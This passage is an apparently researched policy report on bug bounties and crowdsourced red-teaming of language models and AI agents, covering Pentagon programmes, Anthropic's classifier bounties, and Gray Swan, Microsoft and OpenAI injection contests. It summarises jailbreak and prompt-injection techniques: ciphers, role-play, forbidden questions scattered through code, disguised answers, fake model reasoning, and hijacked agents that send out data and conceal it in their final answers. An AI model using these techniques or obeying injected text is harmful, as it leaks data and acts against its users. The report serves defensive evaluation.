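The British agencies also warn about the work of sorting reports, which is already a problem for ordinary software. The maintainers of curl, a small data-transfer program used on many devices, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, later wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the quality had become "way higher than ever before", but that he was spending almost all his days on the reports. Google has cut some Chrome rewards, by up to 90% according to researchers cited by SecurityWeek, and is phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven reports.

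Requiring proof helps filter out worthless reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and closes AI-written reports that turn out to be false or only theoretical. This doesn't help when there are too many good reports to check. Universal jailbreaks are easier to check because a program can put the submitted prompt in front of every question on the list and discard it if the answers are refusals, so staff review only the promising cases. Reports about hijacked agents take more work, since staff may have to rebuild the mailbox or website that the agent was using.

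A harder objection is that bounty programmes depend on developers being able to fix the flaws that participants find. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and CyberScoop reports that some researchers and AI companies think the same of jailbreaks. A developer could keep paying for reports of new wordings without ever blocking them all.

Companies differ in how they treat flaws that have no quick repair. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers paying only if the report points to a specific repair. Anthropic's severity draft does nearly the opposite and treats the lack of a quick repair as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. OpenAI's rule limits how many complaints about how language models work its staff must handle. Anthropic's is better for customers, who most need to know about weaknesses that will still be there next month. Customers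 can often act on a report even if the developer can't. If a researcher shows that a contractor's attachment can make the logistics officer's assistant email out the readiness table, the headquarters can block the assistant's mail to outside addresses the same day.

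## Bounties and crowdsourced tests run by armed forces

An armed force that buys a commercial model can invite people to attack the model instead of leaving that testing to the developer. The US Defense Department has paid hackers to examine its websites since 2016 and later tried similar exercises on language models. It has said much less about what the AI exercises found than about the website findings.

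### Hack the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on some of its public websites in the spring of 2016. Participants had to pass background checks (Lemos, 2016, *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*). HackerOne recruited 1,410 people, according to the department, and the first report arrived 13 minutes after the bounty opened.

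Participants sent 1,189 reports, of which only 138 (about 12%) were valid and unique. HackerOne did much of the sorting, which would normally take hundreds of hours. In a speech reproduced in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*, Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said that more than 250 people had submitted at least one report and that the department had fixed all 138 flaws within little more than a month of the bounty's end.

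The bounty cost $150,000, or about $1,090 per valid flaw, and roughly half of the money went to the hackers. The department itself estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. However, an auditor would also have recorded which parts of the websites it had checked, which a bounty doesn't do. Carter then ordered more bounties and a disclosure policy stating that hackers who report the department's security flaws are acting legally.

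In December 2023 the CDAO launched a bounty that would last a year instead of a few weeks. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, ran it with invited researchers. It began with the public websites of the Defense Digital Service, the CDAO unit in charge of Hack the Pentagon. CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023) describes a "rapid response" option, under which Bugcrowd could, in less than 72 hours, have researchers searching all the department's public systems for a particular critical flaw.

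The continuous bounty started with websites, but its format would suit AI models, because a four-week bounty can test a model its supplier is about to replace. The rapid response option would also be useful when someone publishes a new universal jailbreak, because researchers could quickly find out which of the department's assistants it works on.

### What section 1542 requires

Eight days after that launch, the president signed the defence authorisation act for 2024, whose section 1542 deals with bounties for AI models. The provision came from an amendment to the Senate's bill. Negotiators kept it although the House bill had nothing similar, according to DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program, prize competition*.

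The U.S. Congress required the CDAO, subject to funding, to develop a bug bounty within 180 days (by 19 June 2024) for foundation models "being integrated into the missions and operations" of the department. Under the law, the CDAO "shall develop" the bounty but only "may" carry it out, so an unused plan would comply. Under another clause, the department does not have to run the bounty as a condition of bringing a model into use, so GenAI.mil could lawfully open without one.

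The defence secretary must ensure, "as may be appropriate", that new contracts allow for participation in the bounty. Such a clause matters because hackers may need the supplier's permission to attack a rented model. But the secretary decides when one is appropriate, and the section doesn't require suppliers to fix the flaws hackers find.

The scope is also uncertain because the section's heading refers to "products", while the rules beneath it refer to "models". A bounty limited to the model would miss the document store, tools and permissions. The section's definition of a foundation model covers the LLMs on GenAI.mil but not a system that only recognises vehicles.

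By 22 December 2024 the CDAO also had to brief the congressional defence committees on any bug bounties it considered relevant and on its long-term plans for them. It could have met this duty by describing a bounty on an experimental chatbot. The law doesn't require the office to publish the programme or the briefing, and it is unclear whether the office produced either, or ever ran a bounty under section 1542. A release the office issued 11 days after the deadline describes its crowdsourced AI tests in some detail but doesn't mention section 1542.

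### A bounty for biased answers

In July 2023, before Congress acted on AI bounties, the CDAO asked companies to propose a "bias bounty". The first one ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024. Its purpose was to find unknown risks in LLMs, starting with open-source chatbots, and participants needed no coding experience, according to HSToday (2024).

Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI ran the exercise and scored the entries, and had $24,000 from the department to distribute. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* quotes the brief, which counted an answer as biased if it had a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects, such as women or people with disabilities.

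*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, a security researcher who writes as securingdev, gives the fullest description. Participants typed invented but plausible military tasks into a chat window and clicked a button to report biased answers. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings advanced to a final round, where most of the money went to the top three. An equal split among all 35 would have paid about $690 each.

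He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. When he asked which companies' bids should go forward and included details about their chief executives, it regularly chose firms led by men with English names. It picked healthy young men for medical research, even when he told it to select a diverse group. He got similar results when he asked whom to send to officer training and whose whistleblower complaint to prioritise.

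The judges had no established way to grade such findings, and he found their decisions inconsistent. They rejected answers that contained words like "might" or "likely", so the claim that women were likely to be caretakers at home didn't count. Some findings passed the reproducibility check, but the client then decided without explanation that they weren't biased. About a dozen were no longer counted as valid after he asked for their priority to be corrected. He won, so he had little reason to exaggerate these faults, and he credits the organisers with attempting something new.

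Part of the difficulty was probably the definition, because a disproportionate impact appears across many decisions and a single answer may show very little. securingdev reported that the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which he said would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The true probability is one in a billion, because five people can form ten groups of three and nine more random choices would all have to match the first. But a model that chose purely on merit would also pick the same people every time.

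A better test keeps the candidate's qualifications *q* the same and changes only the protected characteristic, from *a* to *b*. The bias is then the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{selected} \mid q, a) - P(\text{selected} \mid q, b)$$

If the model selects a captain called James in 18 of 20 runs and an otherwise identical captain called Maria in nine of 20, the selection rates differ by 45 percentage points, but anyone who read just one of those conversations might see nothing wrong. During the contest, securingdev moved towards this kind of test by keeping most of a prompt fixed and varying one detail.

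He submitted 150 findings, but the contest's total doesn't seem to be public. Bugcrowd later turned the exercise into a commercial product and quoted ConductorAI's founder, who called the partnership "highly successful". The company didn't say how many findings were valid or identify a military policy that changed because of them. The CDAO had promised only that the results might inform research and policy.

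A partner, BiasBounty.AI, was supposed to run a second bias bounty soon afterwards, but it is unclear whether it did. In a January 2025 release, the CDAO (2025) mentions only one earlier exercise with a financial bounty, which it dates to spring 2024. This could be the second exercise, or the first dated imprecisely. Either way, the office had probably not completed both by then.

### The military medicine test

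That release announced the results of a larger test held in autumn 2024. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran it for the CDAO with the military's health agencies. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tried three popular LLMs in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

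The test was crowdsourced red teaming but apparently not a bounty, since the participants were volunteers from the military health system and neither the release nor the press reports mention payment. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that they used fictional cases instead of patients' records. A spokesperson said some of the biases concerned demographics but revealed little else. The department also refused to name the three models or their makers, saying it had hidden their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a sensible reason to hide them from testers, but it no longer applies once the test is over.

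Later accounts repeated the figure of 800 without its original qualifications. The opening sentence of Perez's article for MeriTalk reported that the test had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities, omitting the word "potential". For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to suggest military uses, and its output included the 800 findings as a reason not to trust an LLM with medical decisions. The paper appeared ten months after the announcement and still described the study behind the number as "yet-unpublished".

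### What 800 findings can mean

Medical staff saw many answers that worried them, about four per person on average, which is a good reason to test such models further before using them on patients. The failure rate can't be calculated, because the department didn't say how many conversations took place. If each of 200 participants had held 20 conversations, 800 findings would mean a problem in one in five conversations. With 100 conversations each, it would be one in 25.

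Severity matters even more. A summary that leaves out a soldier's penicillin allergy could kill him, while one that assumes a surgeon is a man is unfair but unlikely to harm the patient, yet each would count as one finding. A hospital choosing between the three models would also want separate counts for each, since one model could have made most of the dangerous errors.

The release doesn't say whether anyone removed duplicates or checked that each finding was real. If only 12% were real and distinct, as in Hack the Pentagon, about 93 findings would remain. That percentage comes from website flaws and can't be applied to medical chatbots, but it shows that reports can far outnumber actual flaws.

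Duplicates also contain useful information, because they help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose two groups test a model separately. One finds $n_1$ distinct flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. The second group has then found a share $m/n_1$ of the flaws known to the first. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

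If two groups find 40 and 30 flaws, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The groups have found 50 of these, so about ten remain. If only four flaws appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 300, of which the groups have found 66. The method tends to underestimate the total because both groups will find the easy flaws, but even a rough estimate would be more useful to a hospital than just the number found so far.

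The test also needs a baseline, because tired doctors leave things out of their notes too. If a model omitted an important fact from 3% of summaries and doctors omitted one from 5%, a long list of the model's mistakes would be misleading. The testers could have mixed in unlabelled summaries written by people, but the department hasn't said whether they did.

Testers' instructions can also change the count. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed widely in length, in the risks they named and in whether they gave examples. The team then wrote 45 versions, based on five real sets of instructions, and gave them to the same AI attacker for 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions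 of harm with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than moderately specific ones.

The attackers were models, so the effect on 200 clinicians could be different. A dangerous answer that others can reproduce is a problem whatever the tester was told, so Feffer and colleagues go a little too far in calling results "uninterpretable" when they are reported without the instructions. But their warning applies to counts and comparisons. The bias bounty's organisers changed some rules before the final round, so even its two rounds may not be comparable.

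### The promised datasets and playbook

The CDAO said that the medical test would lead to benchmark datasets, collections of test cases that staff could use to evaluate future suppliers. These would be more valuable than the count. If a model gave a dangerous answer about a fictional patient in 2024, the department could test every new model on the same case.

The office was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run crowdsourced tests. Neither the datasets nor the playbook seems to have become public, though the department may have circulated them internally. One reason to keep the datasets private is to prevent developers from preparing for the test cases. That reason is much weaker for a playbook, which allies and hospitals could also use. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the CDAO coordinate a central repository of benchmarks, which would make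 the results of a single pilot less likely to be lost.

Between 31 October and 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency carried out a limited release of a similar tool, a "Clinical AI Agent" that records and analyses conversations, according to a notice beside the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The 2024 cases on summarising notes would be an obvious starting point for testing the tool, but the notice has no information on how the agency tested it.

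### Other armed forces and later programmes

Several other countries have run military bounties for ordinary software. Singapore's defence ministry ran one in 2018 that drew 264 hackers and 97 reports, 35 of them valid. France's armed forces ministry started a bounty in 2019, and Britain's Ministry of Defence completed one with 26 selected hackers in 2021.

Bounties for AI appear to be mainly American so far. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched the web and academic databases and found five bias bounties, all organised from the United States. They weren't looking for bounties on prompt injection or data leaks, and a search of public sources can't find tests that defence ministries keep secret.

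In January 2025 the CDAO was planning further crowdsourced AI tests with other parts of the government. That April, almost all the staff of the Defense Digital Service announced they were leaving, and the department lost much of its experience with bounties. It is unclear whether the planned tests took place or whether a bounty has ever covered the models on GenAI.mil. The reporting programme in the House's 2027 bill wouldn't invite outsiders to look for flaws.

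### Clearances, secrets and suppliers

The organisers of a military bounty have to decide how many people to admit. If each participant independently has a 0.2% chance of finding a certain flaw, a crowd of 1,400 will find it about 94% of the time, but 50 people with security clearances will find it only about 10% of the time. Insiders' knowledge can make up for some of this difference. A nurse may recognise a dangerous dose that a professional hacker would miss, and a logistics officer would notice an impossible convoy route. In one of its two AI exercises, the department let the public attack a chatbot with invented tasks, and in the other it asked its own medical staff to judge medical answers.

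Fictional data can open a test to more people. The department could copy the logistics officer's assistant, fill the copy's store with invented units and let uncleared researchers try to make it email out a readiness table. This would test the model, the tools and the mail rules. Cleared staff would still have to check the real system's permissions, because the test couldn't reveal that a clerk had access to the wrong folder in the real store. If an attack on a classified system works, the report may be classified too, and whoever found the flaw could then never publish it or show it to another employer.

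Suppliers also have to agree to a bounty, because the developer of a rented model or the cloud company that hosts it can object to outsiders attacking it. The department should settle permission in the contract, along with who pays, how quickly the developer must respond and whether the department may warn allies that use the same model. The bias bounty probably avoided most of these problems by using an open-source model, which the organisers could run without a developer's help. That makes a bounty easier to organise, but the results are of little use for assessing the commercial products that most staff use.

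Publishing flaws is riskier for an armed force than for most companies. US Defense Secretary Ash Carter could safely announce 138 flaws in 2016 because his department had repaired all of them. Prompt injection may never be completely repaired, so the department can't wait for a full repair before publishing those flaws. An open bounty also lets a foreign intelligence service take part, learn which attacks work and report nothing.

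How much secrecy helps depends on where the flaw is. An adversary can already practise on the public version of a commercial model, so excluding outsiders from a bounty on that version gives little protection. The military version's permissions, connections and documents are much harder to study from outside. The department could invite the public to attack the commercial version and have a small security-cleared team try the successful attacks on the military one.

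## What company bounties and public contests have found

AI developers and contest organisers have published much more about successful attacks on language models than the US Defense Department has. In two large contests, participants successfully attacked every model. Attackers have also got past Anthropic's filters against questions about weapons, though they found this much harder.

### Anthropic's private bounty

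Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. The list might allow high-school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards writes example questions and answers for each item on the list (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Software then translates or rephrases the examples and disguises some with known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, so it can cover a new danger by adding to the list and generating more examples.

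In the first version, one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a private bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answers.

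The participants worked for roughly 4,700 hours, though the estimate could be off by thousands. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

The prototype was far too strict for normal use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A filter that strict is likely to stop many attacks.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming mistake that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The mistake let up to 128 more tokens reach the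 user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

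Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, so the prize money, as well as practice, may have contributed to the late successes. It counted 339 participants, the same number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried and failed without being counted.

The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The private bounty, by contrast, allowed one retry after feedback for most of its run. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do during a real attack.

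### What Anthropic changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later rounds of the bounty. Attackers had found two main ways past the original pair of classifiers. They could scatter the parts of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. Or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question.

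The disguises made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce the model's accuracy only slightly.

Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This cost 50% more to run than the original pair, so Anthropic added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the newest version, the first stage is a probe, which is cheap because it reuses values that the guarded model has already computed. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

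$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got at least six of eight forbidden answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

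| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

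The newest version had one flaw in 198,000 attempts, which is too little evidence to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust. At the previous version's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 flaws on average, and one or none about half the time. The evidence is stronger that the three later versions as a group improved on the first. Together they had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, while the first version's rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is still rough, because Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between rounds.

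None of the bounty's participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner therefore shows only that the entrants didn't succeed with the time and tools they had.

### OpenAI's unpublished results

OpenAI has run biology bounties for successive systems, including ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties had the same ten-question format and rewards. The announcements give the terms but no results, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from disclosing any. OpenAI offered a higher reward from July 2026, which could mean that nobody had yet won the GPT-5.5 prize, or that the company wanted more attempts after someone had.

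It is also unclear how many problems people have reported through OpenAI's safety bounty. The company now pays more for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. A high reward shows what a company is worried about, but outsiders can't use it to judge how safe the product is.

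### From DEF CON to contests on agents

Public contests usually reveal more. An early one, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, drew roughly 2,500 people, according to a press release from Stormrae (2026), a company promoting its own contest. In short sessions, visitors tried to make chatbots from several developers reveal a hidden credit card number, state a falsehood or fail in some other way. Many had never attacked a model before, so the exercise was a better test of what newcomers can do than of how well a model resists experts.

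The 2024 exercise at DEF CON focused on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to report how the model's behaviour differed from its documentation, and a panel decided which reports to pay for. This was closer to an ordinary bug bounty, and such a report is more useful to a developer than a single bad answer.

That autumn the security firm Gray Swan held its first jailbreaking contest. Gray Swan (2024) reported 631 participants, about 100,000 attempts on 25 models and $40,000 in prizes.

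Gray Swan's next big contest, run in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, tested AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 22 models in 44 invented workplaces, where contestants tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by getting it to show one patient another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed in every kind of scenario. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people from a pool of $171,800.

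*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks hidden in outside data (indirect injection) succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it supports the view that indirect injection is the greater danger for a headquarters.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was the contest most similar to the logistics officer's assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents the attacks that contestants wrote. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. To succeed, an email had to get into the model's input, pass any detector and make the model produce a correctly formatted request to the mail tool. Many other tests put the hostile text straight into the input, which makes the attacker's job easier.

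*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* analyses Gray Swan's later contest on indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Which contest was the largest of 2026 depends on the measure. Stormrae claims 14,959 participants for King Arthur, in which people tried to talk an AI agent into giving up cryptocurrency. Gray Swan offered far more money when it relaunched its contest platform in October, with prizes of $300,000 according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), calls Gray Swan's three-week IPI Black challenge the "largest and most realistic" so far. Reflection is a co-sponsor,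 so this is partly advertising. But the challenge targets agents in software that customers use, which should make its results more relevant to buyers.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

| Test | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty | 183 | 113 reports | 0 universal jailbreaks | No success | $95,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 | over 300,000 | 1 universal jailbreak | over 300,000 | $55,000 |
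| Gray Swan and UK institute, agents | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 29 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | about 31 | $40,000 |
| Stormrae, King Arthur | 14,959 | 64,526 | 5 | about 12,900 | over $28,000 |

According to this table, King Arthur's agent was about 65 times as hard to beat per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's indirect injection contest. That is hard to believe, partly because Stormrae's contestants paid for credits to play and made about four attempts each, while Gray Swan's averaged 585 and could watch an attack fail, adjust it and try again. The Stormrae figures also come only from its own press release.

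The goals differ even more. Anthropic's participants had to use one method to get detailed answers to a whole list of questions, while a single forbidden action was enough in the 2025 agent contest. A universal jailbreak and a forbidden purchase each count as one success, but the jailbreak is far rarer and could do far more harm.

Organisers also count successes differently. The 2025 agent contest had an average success rate of 12.7% per session, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, because a session could contain several attempts. In the indirect injection contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging. Comparing 12.7% from the first contest with 3.2% from the second would suggest a large improvement that may not exist. Both contests published their denominators, unlike the military medicine test.

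The judge's rules can exclude failures that matter from the headline rate. In the indirect injection contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those cases also met the conditions for its final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the harmful actions did. If an agent emails a readiness table to an outsider, admitting it afterwards does little good. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant in such cases, and it was up to four times the headline rate.

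Prizes for many successes encourage people to reuse one trick on easy targets, whereas a single large prize encourages them to work on the hardest ones. The indirect injection contest gave each model a random name for each participant, so that people wouldn't choose models by reputation. This makes its comparison of models fairer than any comparison between contests.

### Whether attacks transfer

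After the indirect injection contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks transferred unevenly between strong and weak models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies.

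Contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample. But the 2025 agent contest found the same pattern with different models and many more attempts, so the pattern is probably real. An attack that works on an armed force's main model may therefore also work on the model it keeps in reserve, particularly if the reserve model is weaker.

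### Whether larger models resist better

A model's developer seems to matter more than its size. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.5, which is about ten times as large as GPT-4o, wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. In the indirect injection contest, models that did better on a difficult science test were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31 between science score and attack success. That correlation isn't statistically significant, but with only 13 models it would have had to reach about ±0.55 to be so, and the contest could easily have missed a moderate effect.

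The pattern is clearer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded less often against the more capable Claude models, at 1.3% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. These models presumably had similar safety training, so the extra capability may have helped them resist attacks. Differences in training between companies can outweigh capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had about the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

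### Whether attackers have to work harder

The best-defended systems now take much more effort to break. People who found an attack that worked on all eight questions against Anthropic's first pair of classifiers needed an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the whole-exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures exclude the time spent by people who failed. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version and found one serious flaw, which didn't work on all eight questions.

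The trend is less clear for agents. Participants in the two Gray Swan contests made 29 and 31 attempts per success, but the second contest had newer models and stricter conditions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Successes came at a fairly steady rate throughout the second contest, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas.

Automation could matter more than either trend, because it makes each attempt cheaper. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an indirect prompt injection contest, while human testers succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). It also compromised a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order.

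Automated attackers also help defenders. An early version of GPT-Red fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time with invented reasoning written to look like the model's own. Human contestants had independently discovered this strategy, and it was their most successful one. After OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are OpenAI's own, and the lower one measures resistance to an attacker that the model had been trained against. An intelligence service with a different automated attacker might succeed more often.

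### What carries over to a military system

The results on jailbreaks apply least well to defence. Anthropic's classifiers protect the public from anonymous users who want help with a weapon. The users of GenAI.mil have named accounts, and someone who set off a filter thousands of times would be easy to find if anyone was monitoring the system. False alarms may also be a bigger problem for military users. A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over the general public's requests, few of which concern nerve agents. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often, so a unit that trains soldiers to survive chemical attacks could find the same filter very frustrating.

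Vetting users does much less against indirect injection, because the attacker only needs someone to open a document. Contest attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most outsiders lack that information, so the organisers treat the contest rates as an upper bound for a single attack of this kind. A foreign agent who sends an inspection report to the logistics officer's division doesn't know what she will ask, which other documents the assistant will retrieve or what its tools are called. A disloyal clerk may know all three, so the contest rates are a better guide to what he could do.

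An intelligence service could easily afford the hours spent in Anthropic's hardest round, which would cost about $350,000 at $200 an hour. Unlike contestants, it could also keep working for a year, combine automated tools with experts and keep any success secret. A result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" is therefore reassuring about criminals and hobbyists but is little evidence of how a system would withstand a major power.

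Secrecy also depends on the attack working the first time. When Gray Swan's organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An intelligence service that tests its attacks on a public version of a model could identify the reliable ones.

A smaller contest tested the kind of protection that should carry over best. In *APort Vault* (2026), people tried to persuade an agent at a simulated bank to pay someone it wasn't allowed to pay, while a separate authorisation layer checked its payments. Contestants made 853 attempts at the hardest level, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. The prize may have been too small to attract the best attackers, and nearly all the attempts came within one week. But a rule about who may receive money works the same way whether the attacker is a hobbyist or a spy. The logistics officer's division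 could also pay people to test the limits on its mail server.
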